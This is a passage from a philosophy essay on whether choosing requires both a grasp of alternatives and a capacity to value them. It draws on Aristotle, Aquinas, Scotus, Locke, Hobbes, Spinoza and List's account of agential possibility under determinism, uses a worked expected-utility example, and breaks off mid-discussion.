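# Does Volition Require Both a Grasp of Alternatives and a Capacity to Value Them?

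## What does it mean to say that volition needs both understanding and valuing?

Volition is the exercise of the capacity to choose what one does. On an old analysis, to will something is to understand what one could do and to choose among those options by what one values. The analysis goes back to medieval philosophers, whose maxim was "Nothing can be willed which is not foreknown" (as translated in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Will*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is still that an agent's beliefs, together with her desires or values, completely determine what she chooses, though some reject this view.

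*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who can walk to campus or take the bus. She looks at the weather forecast and checks whether the buses are on time. If she walks, she will get some exercise, but rain may soak her books. If she takes the bus, she will stay dry, but she may be late. She weighs this up and goes to the bus stop. Her decision depends both on what she thinks would happen on each journey and on how much she minds wet books and lateness. She could hate getting wet, but if she had no idea what would happen on each journey, she wouldn't see that walking had anything to do with it. And even a perfect forecast of both journeys would give her no reason to choose either one if she didn't care about any of the outcomes.

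### The terms

An alternative, or option, is a course of action that a chooser could take, including not acting. The teacher could also stay at home, for example. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be inaccurate, and guides what its owner does. The teacher's belief that the bus is running is a representation. A wet pavement is a sign of rain but not a representation of it, because a pavement can't be inaccurate about the rain.

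Grasping alternatives means representing options and what would follow from them. These representations can be wrong, so a person can choose an option that is not open to her. For example, a teacher who has not heard that the bus drivers went on strike an hour ago can still decide to take the bus.

Valuing, in the thin sense the analysis needs, is a capacity to rank or favour options or outcomes in a way that moves the chooser to act. It need not involve feeling anything or approving of what one favours. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette while wishing she did not want it values the cigarette in this sense. In a 1971 article discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt took desires about one's own desires, like the smoker's wish, to be the mark of a person. Such desires are a stronger kind of valuing, closer to endorsement.

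Valuing can also be defined too thinly. Economists who hold "revealed preference theory" treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, so whoever chooses one thing over another prefers it by definition. If valuing meant only this, the claim that choosing requires valuing would be trivially true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice. In the analysis of volition, valuing must also help explain the choice, whether or not it is a judgement.

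Older writers called understanding and will faculties. A faculty is a capacity that we identify by what it does, without assuming that it has its own organ or brain region. We identify memory, for example, by the fact that people remember things.

Most of the modern literature is about agency, the capacity to act, which is broader than volition. On the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. A driver who changes gear in the middle of a conversation can meet this condition without deciding anything. In a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, Alfred Mele suggests that someone who makes a decision forms an intention in order to settle a practical question she faces. So an organism that acts without representing any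 options is a problem for a theory of agency that requires representations, but it is a problem for the analysis of volition only if the organism also chooses.

Free will is a separate question, about whether a choice is up to the chooser in a sense that determinism, for instance, might rule out. The teacher chooses the bus whatever the answer, and Adlam and colleagues state that their conditions for agency are compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. Moral responsibility also takes more than volition. A toddler who picks the bigger biscuit has chosen it, but nobody blames her as they would blame an adult. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List counts an entity that acts on its beliefs and goals as an intentional agent, but regards moral agency as more demanding.

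Consciousness is harder to set aside. Defenders of the standard theory point out that an agent need not consciously deliberate about her reasons, but it does not follow that a being with no experience at all could choose. The definition of volition leaves that question open.

### Four claims in one

Someone who accepts the old analysis in full accepts four claims, and she could give up any of them and keep the rest:

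1. Choosing requires a grasp of alternatives (the alternatives claim).
2. Choosing requires valuing (the valuing claim).
3. Grasping alternatives and valuing are two capacities and not one capacity under two names (the distinctness claim).
4. Whatever has both capacities has what it takes to choose (the sufficiency claim).

All four claims have critics. Some philosophers explain skilled activity such as jazz improvisation without any mental representations, and if improvising involves choosing, they must reject the alternatives claim. Others believe that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent, which is hard to reconcile with the valuing claim. Spinoza, as quoted in the Catholic Encyclopedia, held that will and intellect are one and the same. A philosopher today who thinks that wanting something is just believing it to be good also rejects the distinctness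 claim.

Grasping alternatives and valuing them are distinct if what a chooser understands can change while what she values stays the same, and vice versa. They could be distinct in this sense even if no creature ever had one capacity without the other, and even if the same brain tissue carried out both.

The sufficiency claim is the boldest of the four, and people who defend something like it usually add a condition. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Philip Pettit hold that representational states, motivational states and a capacity to process these and act on them are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. The capacity to act matters because a person could see that the bus was her best option by her own values and still lie in bed, unable to get up.

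It is also not enough for the states to cause the movement. Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip slackens. His belief, desire and intention cause exactly the movement he had in mind, yet loosening his grip is not something he does. The sufficiency claim therefore needs a clause about how understanding and valuing work together to produce the act. Philosophers have been trying to specify the right kind of causation ever since, but they have not agreed on an answer.

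Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, raises another doubt: as the mechanisms for choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex, a system is more at risk of undermining with one output what it was aiming to achieve with another. Shea thinks that representational accounts of AI agency imply a need for mechanisms that keep behaviour coherent, and that their proponents rarely say so. This is weaker evidence against sufficiency than the climber example, because Shea grants that substantial incoherence is normal in human action, and people who work against themselves are still making choices. Coherence looks more like a condition on choosing well, or on being one chooser over time, than on choosing at all.

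### A formal version

Adlam and colleagues, who work on philosophy and quantum theory at Chapman University, give a compact modern version of the analysis. They assume that an agent must be able to build a world-model, use it to predict the probable results of each available action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. By a world-model they mean the agent's internal representation of its surroundings and its place in them. They present these abilities as necessary conditions but do not claim that they are sufficient.

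The procedure runs as follows. The agent takes in information and builds the model. She then makes a copy of it for each action open to her, and in each copy she models herself performing that action. This gives her a probability for each outcome that might follow. Her values supply a utility for each outcome, a number for how much she likes or dislikes it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

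$$E_i = \sum_j p^i_j \, U^i_j$$

Here $p^i_j$ is the probability of outcome $O_j$ if she performs action $A_i$, and $U^i_j$ is the utility of that outcome given that action. She performs whichever action has the highest $E_i$.

In the walking example the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, and the walker cares about nothing else on the way. A wet walk is then worth −5 and a dry one +5, so that

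$$E_{\text{walk}} = (0.8 \times -5) + (0.2 \times 5) = -3.$$

Adlam and colleagues do not assign a number to the bus. Suppose it has a 0.5 chance of running late, and the teacher values a delay at −4 and a punctual ride at 0. The bus then has an expected value of −2, and she takes it.

If the forecast improves so that the chance of rain is 0.4, and her values stay the same, walking is worth (0.4 × −5) + (0.6 × 5) = +1, and she walks. If the forecast stays bad but she values exercise at +8 instead of +5, a wet walk is worth −2 and a dry one +8. Walking is then worth (0.8 × −2) + (0.2 × 8) = 0, and she again walks. Her beliefs and values are separate inputs to her choice, since changing either one alone can reverse it.

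If $e$ is the worth of exercise and $r$ is the chance of rain, walking is worth $e - 10r$, and the teacher walks when that is more than −2. When exercise is worth +5, she walks if the chance of rain is below 0.7. When the chance of rain is 0.8, she walks if exercise is worth more than +6.

The formula gives the distinctness claim a clear meaning, but the evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere. Probabilities and utilities can vary separately in the formula because it was written with a separate place for each. Whether a person, a rat or a computer program has one state that plays the part of $p$ and another that plays the part of $U$ depends on how that person, rat or program works.

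The valuing claim gets even less support, because valuing is not one of the three conditions. Adlam and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed set of values or desires, which the utilities express. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out people who discover what they want while deciding, and it is no argument against the view that a chooser could do without values.

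Adlam and colleagues' conditions are also stricter than the thin definition of valuing. They borrow a classification of artificial agents from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In it, a goal-based robot taxi compares routes until it finds one that gets the passenger there on time, while a utility-based taxi scores the routes for time, cost and comfort and picks the best. Adlam and colleagues say that the utility-based taxi is closest to what they mean by an agent. But the goal-based taxi also favours some outcomes over others and acts accordingly, so it would count as a valuer in the thin sense.

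The teacher doesn't have to do this arithmetic before she leaves home. Adlam and colleagues call the formula an unrealistic idealisation, and they ask only that an agent be able to pick the best action reliably, though not every time. She also doesn't need to have the figure −2 for the bus in her head. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to get such figures from preferences between gambles. Suppose a wet walk has a utility of −5 and a dry one +5. If the teacher finds the bus exactly as good as a walk with a 0.7 chance of rain, then the bus has a utility of 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so she would make the same choices if we multiplied the utility of every outcome by 4 and added 1. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain constraints can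 be treated as if she had numerical beliefs and desires, and that the theory does not presuppose that she has precise ones.

### Choosers unlike us

When the teacher's neighbour takes the bus, we accept that he chose to without checking a list of conditions, because he has the same kind of body and brain as we do and we know from our own experience what choosing is like. This inference is weaker for an octopus. For a company or a robot, we have no shared biology to infer from, so we must rely mostly on an analysis of what a chooser must be able to do.

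List uses his conditions in just this way. His first example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. He then applies the same conditions to animals, organised groups and robots, and argues that some of each are intentional agents.

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, instead divide agency into seven capacities: representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours; having goals or a value function; combining these into expected values; selecting a behaviour; planning; learning; and doing all this without outside control. The first two correspond to the two halves of the old analysis. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, and a robotic vacuum cleaner can learn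 the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to being an agent, so long as we keep its limits in view. If they are right, there may often be no yes-or-no answer to whether something has volition, and it would be better to ask how much of each capacity it has.

Small differences in the conditions for agency lead to opposite verdicts about what counts as an agent. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency describes, require an agent to maintain itself by its own metabolism but not to represent anything. They count bacteria as agents and exclude the artificial systems that List's conditions let in. Adlam and colleagues use their conditions to exclude any purely quantum system. If a theory implied that a neighbour doesn't choose, we could reject that verdict, because we are surer that he chooses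 than we are of any theory of choosing. We have no such confidence about a robot or a firm, so anyone who doubts a verdict about one has to identify the wrong condition and give a reason for dropping it.

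## Are intellect and will two powers or one?

Aristotle used a version of this analysis to say who can choose, long before medieval philosophers put it into a maxim. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and that we do not say an adult who acts on the spur of the moment chose to do so. He arrives at his own account of choice by ruling out others. Choice can't be appetite, because people who give in to temptation act with appetite but not by choice, while those who resist do the reverse. It can't be wishing, because people can wish to live forever or wish that some athlete would win, but they can't choose these things. And it can't be opinion, because opinions are true or false whereas choices are good or bad, and some people have fairly good opinions but still choose badly.

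Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power", meaning a desire that results from deliberation. People deliberate only about what they can bring about, and only where the outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, but about how. If there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about, and works backwards until he reaches something he can do himself, which he then does first. A teacher who has to get to campus, for example, settles on the bus, works out that she must be at the stop by eight, and puts on her coat. Later in the book, Aristotle calls choice either reason that desires or desire that reasons, and he doesn't say which.

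Aristotle argues in *De Anima* (available in English on the website Classics in the History of Psychology) that thought and desire both contribute to action. A person can think of something terrifying without deciding to avoid it. A physician knows how to heal but often isn't healing anyone, so knowledge alone doesn't produce the act. Desire alone doesn't either, because people who resist temptation feel the desire and don't act on it. Aristotle nevertheless concludes that only one faculty, appetite, moves an animal. Thought never produces movement without appetite, since whoever acts on a calculation also wishes for the result, and wishing is a form of appetite. But appetite can produce movement against calculation.

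Aristotle's examples give considerable support to the claim that intellect and will are distinct. The physician's knowledge stays the same while what he wants changes, and with it what he does. Conversely, someone who needs money and discovers that he can't get it gives up the search, though he wants it as much as before. Studies of animals with brain lesions test the same separation more directly. But we could describe all of this without mentioning two powers, and in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle treats an action as the conclusion of an inference. Someone who thinks that every man ought to walk, and that he himself is a man, at once walks. There is no further step at which a will accepts or refuses the conclusion. Interpreters still disagree about whether Thomas Aquinas added such a step.

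### Aquinas's sequence

Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, sorted Aristotle's ideas into powers of the soul. In his *Summa Theologiae*, he states objections to each position before defending it. He uses "will" to cover both wanting an end, such as health, and choosing the means to it. Volition, in the sense of settling what one does, is closest to what he calls choice.

*Of The Appetitive Powers In General* considers the objection that one power should be enough for both knowing and wanting, since we want the same things that we know. It replies that we know and want the same thing under different aspects, and that a difference of aspect requires a different power. For example, we know a loaf as something we can perceive or understand, and we want it as something good for us.

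This reply is weak on its own. Aquinas grants that a single power of sight perceives white things and things of other colours, because it perceives them all as coloured. He also grants that good falls under truth, as one of the things we understand. Someone who thinks goodness is just another feature we can know a loaf to have could therefore accept both aspects and still argue for a single power.

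Aquinas gives a better argument in *Question 82. The will*, New Advent's English text of another part of the *Summa*. When a person understands something, the idea of it is in her. When she wills something, she is inclined towards the thing itself, as it exists outside her. An architect can fully understand a house before anyone has laid a brick, but if she wants the house, the idea of it will not satisfy her. Understanding and willing therefore have different effects, and if we identify a faculty by what it does, that is a good reason to count intellect and will as two powers.

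Aquinas's example of how the two work together is a sick man who comes to want a cure. The example is in *Of That Which Moves The Will*, and with the stages that Aquinas distinguishes elsewhere it runs as follows:

1. The man thinks of health as something good for him.
2. He wants it, though so far this may be no more than a wish.
3. He intends it, which means that he sets out to get it by some means or other.
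4. He takes counsel, that is, he deliberates about the means, and finds that a physician could heal him.
5. If several means would work, he consents to each of them and then judges which is best.
6. He chooses that one.
7. He uses his other powers to carry out the choice, for instance by walking to the physician's house.

*Human Acts*, an outline of Thomist psychology, lists five acts of will in sequence (wish, intention, consent, choice, and joy in the goal once the person has attained it) and puts a directive act of the intellect before each. A person can wish for something without intending it. A healthy woman who never thinks about her health would still say, if asked, that she wants to be healthy, but she isn't doing anything about it.

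The sequence seems to go in a circle. The sick man deliberates because he wants to be well, so his will sets his intellect to work. But he wants to be well because he thinks health is good, so his intellect sets his will to work. Aquinas answers that each acts on the other in a different way, and he compares this to eyesight. A person has to open her eyes to see at all, but whether she sees white or black depends on what is in front of her. Similarly, the will accounts for whether she thinks about a question (Aquinas calls this the exercise of the act), and the intellect accounts for what she wants when she wants something (the determination of the act).

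That still leaves a regress. If a person needs an earlier thought for every act of will, and she must will that thought too, she could never begin to will anything. In the text New Advent publishes, Aquinas stops the regress on the side of the intellect. Every act of will needs an earlier apprehension, but some apprehensions come without an earlier act of will. This is his main reason for saying that will presupposes intellect, and it does not depend on his theology, because nobody can want a thing under a description that has never crossed her mind. Aquinas adds that even a true thought moves the will only if the person apprehends the thing as good or desirable, just as a picture of a wolf frightens nobody who sees no harm in it.

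He also thinks that something outside a person must first start her willing, and he identifies it with God. He mentions that we begin to want to make a fire when our bodies are cold, but on his view the cold explains only what we come to want, not why we begin to will anything at all. A reader who sees no separate question there can accept the cold as the full explanation.

The sixth step, choice, matters most for volition. In *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, Aquinas says that choice is materially an act of the will but formally an act of reason. He compares it to a brave act performed for the love of God, which is materially an act of courage, because the person faces danger, but formally an act of love, because love directs it. Likewise, choice consists of wanting, because it is a movement towards something good, but reason directs the wanting by comparing the options. The teacher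 wants the bus as the drier way to campus. If she had compared nothing, she might still be fond of buses, but she wouldn't be choosing this one over walking. The comparison comes before the choice and is not part of it.

Aquinas divides the work in the same way in *Of Free-will*, where he says that we judge by counsel that one thing is preferable to another, and the appetite accepts the judgement. He could mean that the appetite always accepts it, in which case the will only turns the judgement into action. Or he could mean that the will can decline, in which case a person's judgement that the bus is best doesn't settle whether she takes it.

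### What settles the choice?

Readers of Aquinas have disagreed about this for most of a century. Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, sets out the intellectualist reading with the case of a man who intends to cross the sea. If he finds three ships equally seaworthy, he picks one arbitrarily. But if he decides that one is best, all things considered, he must choose it, so long as he still intends to sail. His will supplied the intention that set him deliberating, and his judgement that one ship is best determines which he chooses. The main argument for this view is that it explains why people choose as they do. The man chose that ship because of the good he saw in it. If a will could move without any such judgement, its choices would be made for no reason and we could not make sense of them.

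On the voluntarist reading of Aquinas, which prevailed for much of the twentieth century, the will has some causal authority of its own. Franciscan critics in the late thirteenth century wanted the will to have this authority but thought Aquinas had failed to provide it. They complained that, for him, people can will either of two things only because they can see either as good, so the power to choose between them belongs to the intellect and the will has it only derivatively. They also objected that a person who has seen which option is best seems unable to choose anything else. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned a list of propositions, including the claim that the will cannot abstain from what reason prescribes.

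Aquinas says that people choose freely. In *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, he argues that every particular good has some drawback, so a person can always find a reason to reject it. Happiness is the only exception, because nobody can find anything wrong with it, so everyone necessarily wants it. He also considers the objection that a hungry man halfway between two equally appetising portions of food would have no more reason to move towards one than the other. Aquinas replies that the man can look for some respect in which one portion is better.

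In *Free Will vs. Free Choice in Aquinas’ De Malo*, Andrews shows why this reply is incomplete. Suppose the man decides to compare the portions by size and takes the larger one. He could have compared them by flavour, so something must explain why he went by size. If a further judgement explains it, we can ask the same question about that judgement. If no judgement does, then at some point the will just chooses. Andrews thinks Aquinas accepts the second answer. On this reading, deliberation rarely proves that one option is best, and when it doesn't, the will remains free to act or not. Andrews admits that Aquinas never explains how the will then chooses, and suggests that there may be nothing further to explain.

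Another way to give the will some control is through attention. In *Disputed Question About Evil*, Aquinas holds that nothing ever makes it necessary for a person to exercise her will, even if what she would will is fixed once she does, because she can always stop thinking about the matter. Dewan, in *St. Thomas and the Causes of Free Choice*, describes a reading by David Gallagher that goes further, on which a choice is truly free only if the will determines which aspects of a thing the intellect considers. Dewan reasonably asks whether this starts an infinite series. To turn my attention from the price of a ship to its rigging, I must already have some thought of the rigging. The series has to end either in a thought I did not will, as intellectualists accept, or in an act of will that no thought of mine settled, as voluntarists insist.

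Daniel Westberg tried to dissolve the dispute. He argues that both sides picture intellect and will as acting in sequence, whereas Aquinas uses the language of form and matter to describe every choice as a joint product in which neither comes first. Bowlin answers that this won't satisfy the voluntarists, because if the intellect specifies what a person wills, it makes no difference to them whether the two acts are simultaneous or sequential. He thinks Aquinas never had a single theory, but used an intellectualist psychology to describe ordinary human action and a voluntarist one to explain how Adam, who knew better, could sin. Bowlin's reading fits the conflicting passages better than Westberg's, though it also means that Aquinas can't settle the question for us.

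John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the generation after Aquinas, argues that the will is the rational power and the intellect is not. He relies on Aristotle's distinction between powers like heat, which can only heat, and rational powers, which can produce opposite results, as medical skill can cure or poison. Once I understand a proof, I can't refuse to understand it. But when I have seen that an option is good, I can will it, will something else, or will nothing. Scotus agrees with Aquinas that the will can't act until the intellect has presented something to it, but he denies that any judgement, even about happiness itself, is enough to determine what a person wills. He says we can give no further cause for why the will willed one thing and not another, except that the will is the kind of cause that can do either.

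Joseph Incandela, whom Bowlin discusses, objects that nobody is free to this degree. People love some things and not others because of where they were born, how their parents raised them and luck, and they choose against that background. This description is fair, but it counts mainly against the idea that we choose our ultimate ends. Scotus could drop that idea and still hold that the teacher might walk despite valuing dry books and knowing that the bus will keep them dry.

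Both sides agree that choosing takes understanding and will. They disagree about whether a person's understanding and values ever leave a choice open, so this is a dispute about the sufficiency claim. The example of the three equally good ships shows that they sometimes do, since the traveller boards one without having any reason to prefer it. So a chooser needs some way of picking when her values don't rank the options. This could be as simple as taking whichever ship she saw first, and it need not be a power to reject the ship she thinks best. The usual argument that we have such a power appeals to freedom, not to what choosing requires.

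### Locke and Ryle

Locke would have seen this whole debate as a confusion about language. In the chapter on power in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he accepts that people have a power to think and a power to choose, and he is happy to call these understanding and will. He objects that philosophers went on to treat the powers as agents, saying that the will orders or obeys, as though there were several persons inside one. On the same principle, he says, we could suppose that a singing faculty sings and a dancing faculty dances, when in fact a person sings and dances because he has the ability. Locke also denies that one ability can act on another. Singing a particular song may lead someone to dance, but the power to sing does nothing to the power to dance. For the same reason, he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the will is free, since freedom is a power and only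 an agent can have powers.

Aquinas invites the objection that he treats faculties as agents. He compares the will to a king who governs the governors of his cities, and he says that reason rules the passions as a statesman rules free citizens, who may disobey. But he also writes that a man moves himself to act by his free will and determines himself by his reason. If a faculty is only a capacity, we can restate his theory in terms of the person who has it. "The intellect presents the bus to the will as good" becomes "the teacher thinks the bus would be good, and so she wants to take it". The restatement describes one agent with two states, a thought and the desire it helps to cause. Locke allows for this when he says that a particular thought may be the occasion of a particular volition.

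Locke also argues that will is distinct from wanting. A man I can't refuse may make me try to persuade someone else of something. I may then choose to speak as persuasively as I can while hoping that I fail. This is compatible with the thin form of the valuing claim, since I do value obliging the man, but it means that someone's choices don't always reveal which outcome of her act she would like best.

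Locke's objection keeps some of its force against one kind of voluntarism, on which the intellect lays out the options and the will then looks them over and picks one. To look them over, the will would have to understand them, so it would need an intellect of its own, and there would be a small chooser inside the chooser. Scotus can instead say that the teacher, with all her understanding and all her reasons, could still have chosen either option. This is a claim about causes, and Locke's objection doesn't apply to it.

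Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacks the theory that a movement is voluntary if an inner act of will, called a volition, causes it. He points out that nobody ever reports having performed five quick volitions before lunch, and that no one can say whether volitions are strong or weak, or how to get better at them. His main argument is a dilemma. Suppose a man fires a gun, and the theory says he did so voluntarily because he first willed to pull the trigger. If he couldn't help willing it, it is absurd to call the shot voluntary. If the willing was voluntary, then by the theory an earlier volition must have caused it, and a still earlier one must have caused that, without end. Ryle adds that if volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary, they can hardly be good or wicked either, although moral philosophers had introduced them largely as the things that deserve praise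 and blame.

The regress depends on the premise that an act is voluntary only if a separate act of will comes before it, which the old analysis does not need. On a functional reading, the man chose to fire if his firing came about in the right way from his grasp of what he could do and from what he valued. He doesn't also have to choose to choose. He might choose before he fires, as when someone decides in the morning and acts in the afternoon, or he might choose in the act of firing. Aquinas saw a similar regress and blocked it by holding that some thoughts arise without any act of will.

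The other half of the dilemma, about a man who can't help willing as he does, concerns his freedom and responsibility. Ryle's point about lunch is also true, but people do report decisions and remember hesitating over them. The part of his criticism that remains is the demand for an account of "the right way", familiar from Davidson's climber. Saying that the climber lacked a volition doesn't meet that demand, because it only names the missing condition.

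### Spinoza and Hobbes

Spinoza's statement that will and intellect are the same is narrower than a flat denial of the distinctness claim, as his argument for it in the second part of the *Ethics* (1677) shows. He was arguing against Descartes, who held that the intellect only entertains ideas and that a separate act of will affirms or denies them. Spinoza takes the thought that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Affirming this requires the idea of a triangle, and having a proper idea of a triangle includes affirming it, so the affirmation is nothing over and above the idea. He thinks the same is true of every other idea. A child who imagined a winged horse, and had nothing else in mind to exclude it, would take the horse to exist. On his view, to suspend judgement is just to perceive that we don't know enough.

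The argument works better for triangles than for winged horses, since adults entertain thousands of ideas without believing them, and Spinoza has to say that some other idea prevents us from believing each one. But even if the argument works for every idea, it shows only that judging does not take two faculties. Spinoza says that by "will" he means here the power to affirm and deny, not desire. When he turns to desire in the third part, he says that we judge things good because we want them, and not the other way around. Someone who holds this can't also think that wanting something consists in believing it to be good, as some later philosophers have proposed. Spinoza's position therefore gives opponents of the distinctness claim less support than his slogan suggests.

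Spinoza's second argument is closer to Locke's. He says that there are only particular thoughts and particular volitions, and that the intellect and the will are related to them as stoniness is to individual stones. This rules out faculties as things in their own right, but not as capacities.

Hobbes made the simplest proposal in *Leviathan* (1651): the will is the last appetite or aversion before an act. When someone considers doing something, its good and bad consequences come to mind by turns, and each raises an appetite or an aversion. Hobbes calls this series deliberation, and it ends when the person acts or decides that the thing is impossible. The teacher thinks of the exercise and is drawn to walking, thinks of her wet books and is put off, thinks of the late bus and is drawn to walking again, and finally thinks of the books once more and heads for the stop. Her last aversion was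 her will, and there was no other act of willing. Hobbes says other animals have the same alternation of appetites, so they deliberate and therefore also have will.

Hobbes argues against the scholastic philosophers' definition of will as rational appetite. If it were right, he says, nobody could act voluntarily against reason, and people plainly do. He instead defines will as an appetite that results from deliberation. The wording is very close to Aristotle's "deliberate desire", but Hobbes means much less by deliberation.

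A functional definition of "faculty" does not weaken Hobbes's account, which posits no agents inside the agent and no further volition behind a volition. He describes what a set of states does, using fewer parts than Aquinas. He keeps appetite and foresight, because the thought of consequences raises the appetites, but he drops any separate capacity to compare the options and want the one that comes out best. A defender of Aquinas therefore has to show that this capacity has some function.

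The argument from unreasonable acts is the easier part to answer. According to *Of That Which Moves The Will*, passion changes how things look, so that something seems good to an angry man which doesn't seem good to him when he is calm. He acts against reason in the sense that he would judge differently when calm, but he still pursues what seems good to him at the time. This saves the definition, but if "rational appetite" includes what an angry man wants while he is angry, it is closer to Hobbes's last appetite.

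Aristotle's reply is more useful. In the text on Classics in the History of Psychology, he says that working out whether to do this or that requires a single standard of measurement, and that whoever does it must combine several images into one. Hobbes's series includes no such standard. The teacher's aversion to wet books might have come last only because the bus arrived. If she had compared the two journeys, her choice would depend on how much she minds each drawback, not on the order in which she thought of them. Hobbes's account also has trouble explaining decisions made in advance. She can decide on Sunday to take the bus on Monday, even though no act immediately follows her last appetite. She could also go back and forth all Sunday evening, using both foresight and appetite, without deciding anything.

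These replies show that comparing is a real function that Hobbes leaves out, but they do not show that choice requires it. A hungry dog sees a piece of meat next to a man with a stick. It goes forward, backs off, goes forward again and finally snatches the meat. Hobbes would say that the dog deliberated and willed. Aquinas, who denied that animals compare anything, would say that it never chose. Neither answer follows from the claim that understanding and valuing are two capacities alone. The dog has some sense of what is in front of it and wants the meat, so the disagreement is about how much it must grasp about its options for snatching the meat to count as a choice.

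## Must a chooser represent alternatives?

Whether the dog chose to snatch the meat depends on which of three requirements a chooser has to meet. Alternatives may have to exist, so that the dog could have run away. The dog may have to represent them, so that it has some grasp of running away as a thing it could do. Or it may have to compare them. Philosophers often use the phrase "having alternatives" without distinguishing these requirements, but an agent can meet one without meeting another. A prisoner who doesn't realize that his guard forgot to lock the cell could leave, but he doesn't represent leaving as something he can do. A teacher who plans to take the bus, unaware that the drivers are on strike, represents an option that doesn't exist. Someone can also think of two options and take one without comparing them.

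In Locke's *Essay*, people carry a sleeping man into a room and lock the door. He wakes to find someone there he has longed to talk to, and he gladly stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily, although he couldn't leave. The man doesn't know the door is locked, so he can still think of leaving, and Locke says he prefers to stay. The case therefore counts only against the requirement that alternatives exist, not the requirement that the chooser represent them. Even so, the man had one real alternative, because he could have got up and tried the door.

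Harry Frankfurt's 1969 article on alternate possibilities describes a case in which someone makes a choice but could not have chosen otherwise. Black wants Jones to vote for a particular candidate. He can tell what Jones is about to decide and can make him decide differently, but he will do so only if Jones is about to choose the other candidate. Jones thinks it over and decides on his own to vote as Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is still responsible for his vote, although he could not have decided otherwise. Critics reply that Jones could at least have begun to lean the other way, since Black needs some sign to react to. But beginning to lean towards something isn't yet choosing it, so this reply doesn't show that Jones could have made another choice. Jones still chose his candidate after considering both.

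When Martin Luther was asked to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Daniel Dennett takes this as a free choice by someone who had no alternative. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) gives an everyday example of the same use of "can't" when he writes, "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings." List's reading is more natural, since nothing stopped Luther from saying that he recanted.

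Luther's case is a bigger problem for the requirement that a chooser compare alternatives. He certainly represented recanting, because his questioners had just asked him to do it, but he may never have weighed it against standing firm. Similarly, an honest official can choose to refuse a bribe without first comparing it with her salary. But if she left an envelope on the table without realising it was a bribe, she wouldn't have chosen to refuse a bribe. All three cases are consistent with the requirement that a chooser represent alternatives.

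### Agential possibility

Someone might accept that the locked room is an oddity and still hold that people ordinarily choose among options that are really open. Determinism seems to rule this out, because under determinism the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. List (2012) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that options can be open to an agent even if determinism is true.

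Suppose the teacher is standing in her kitchen at ten to eight. Her brain could be in either of two physical states, *a* and *b*, which differ only in the positions of a few ions. Her beliefs, values and surroundings are the same in either case, and so is her history when described in psychological terms. Given the laws of physics, she will walk if her brain is in *a* and take the bus if it is in *b*. Each physical state has exactly one possible future, but her psychological state has two because it is compatible with both *a* and *b*. List calls both journeys agentially possible.

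He states this formally with histories. A physical history $h$ assigns a physical state to every moment, and $h_t$ is the part of it up to time $t$. Determinism says that for any two possible histories,

$$h_t = h'_t \;\Rightarrow\; h = h'.$$

A function $\sigma$ converts each physical state into the agent-level state it produces, and so converts physical histories into agent-level ones. Because several physical states can produce the same agent-level state, two physical histories that differ from the beginning can satisfy

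$$\sigma(h)_t = \sigma(h')_t \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(h) \neq \sigma(h').$$

The agent-level histories then branch, even though the physical histories never do. An action is agentially possible at $t$ if the agent performs it in at least one history that matches the actual agent-level history up to $t$.

Many philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism use a simpler test. They say the teacher could have walked if, had she tried to, she would have. List rejects this test because a person with a deep enough obsession might never be able to try, and we wouldn't say that such a person can do otherwise. He prefers agent-level possibility because our best explanations of human behaviour work at that level. Political scientists explaining a vote, for example, assume that the voter had several parties to choose from.

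The obvious objection is that this openness exists only because the description is coarse. If I put a coin under a cup without looking, the state "coin under the cup" is compatible with both heads and tails, even though the coin already has one side facing up. McCarthy makes a similar point about a chess program. Superhuman Martians could work out its next move from the electronics, while a human player may only be able to narrow it down to two. The human's model, which leaves the move open, approximates a system in which the move is already determined.

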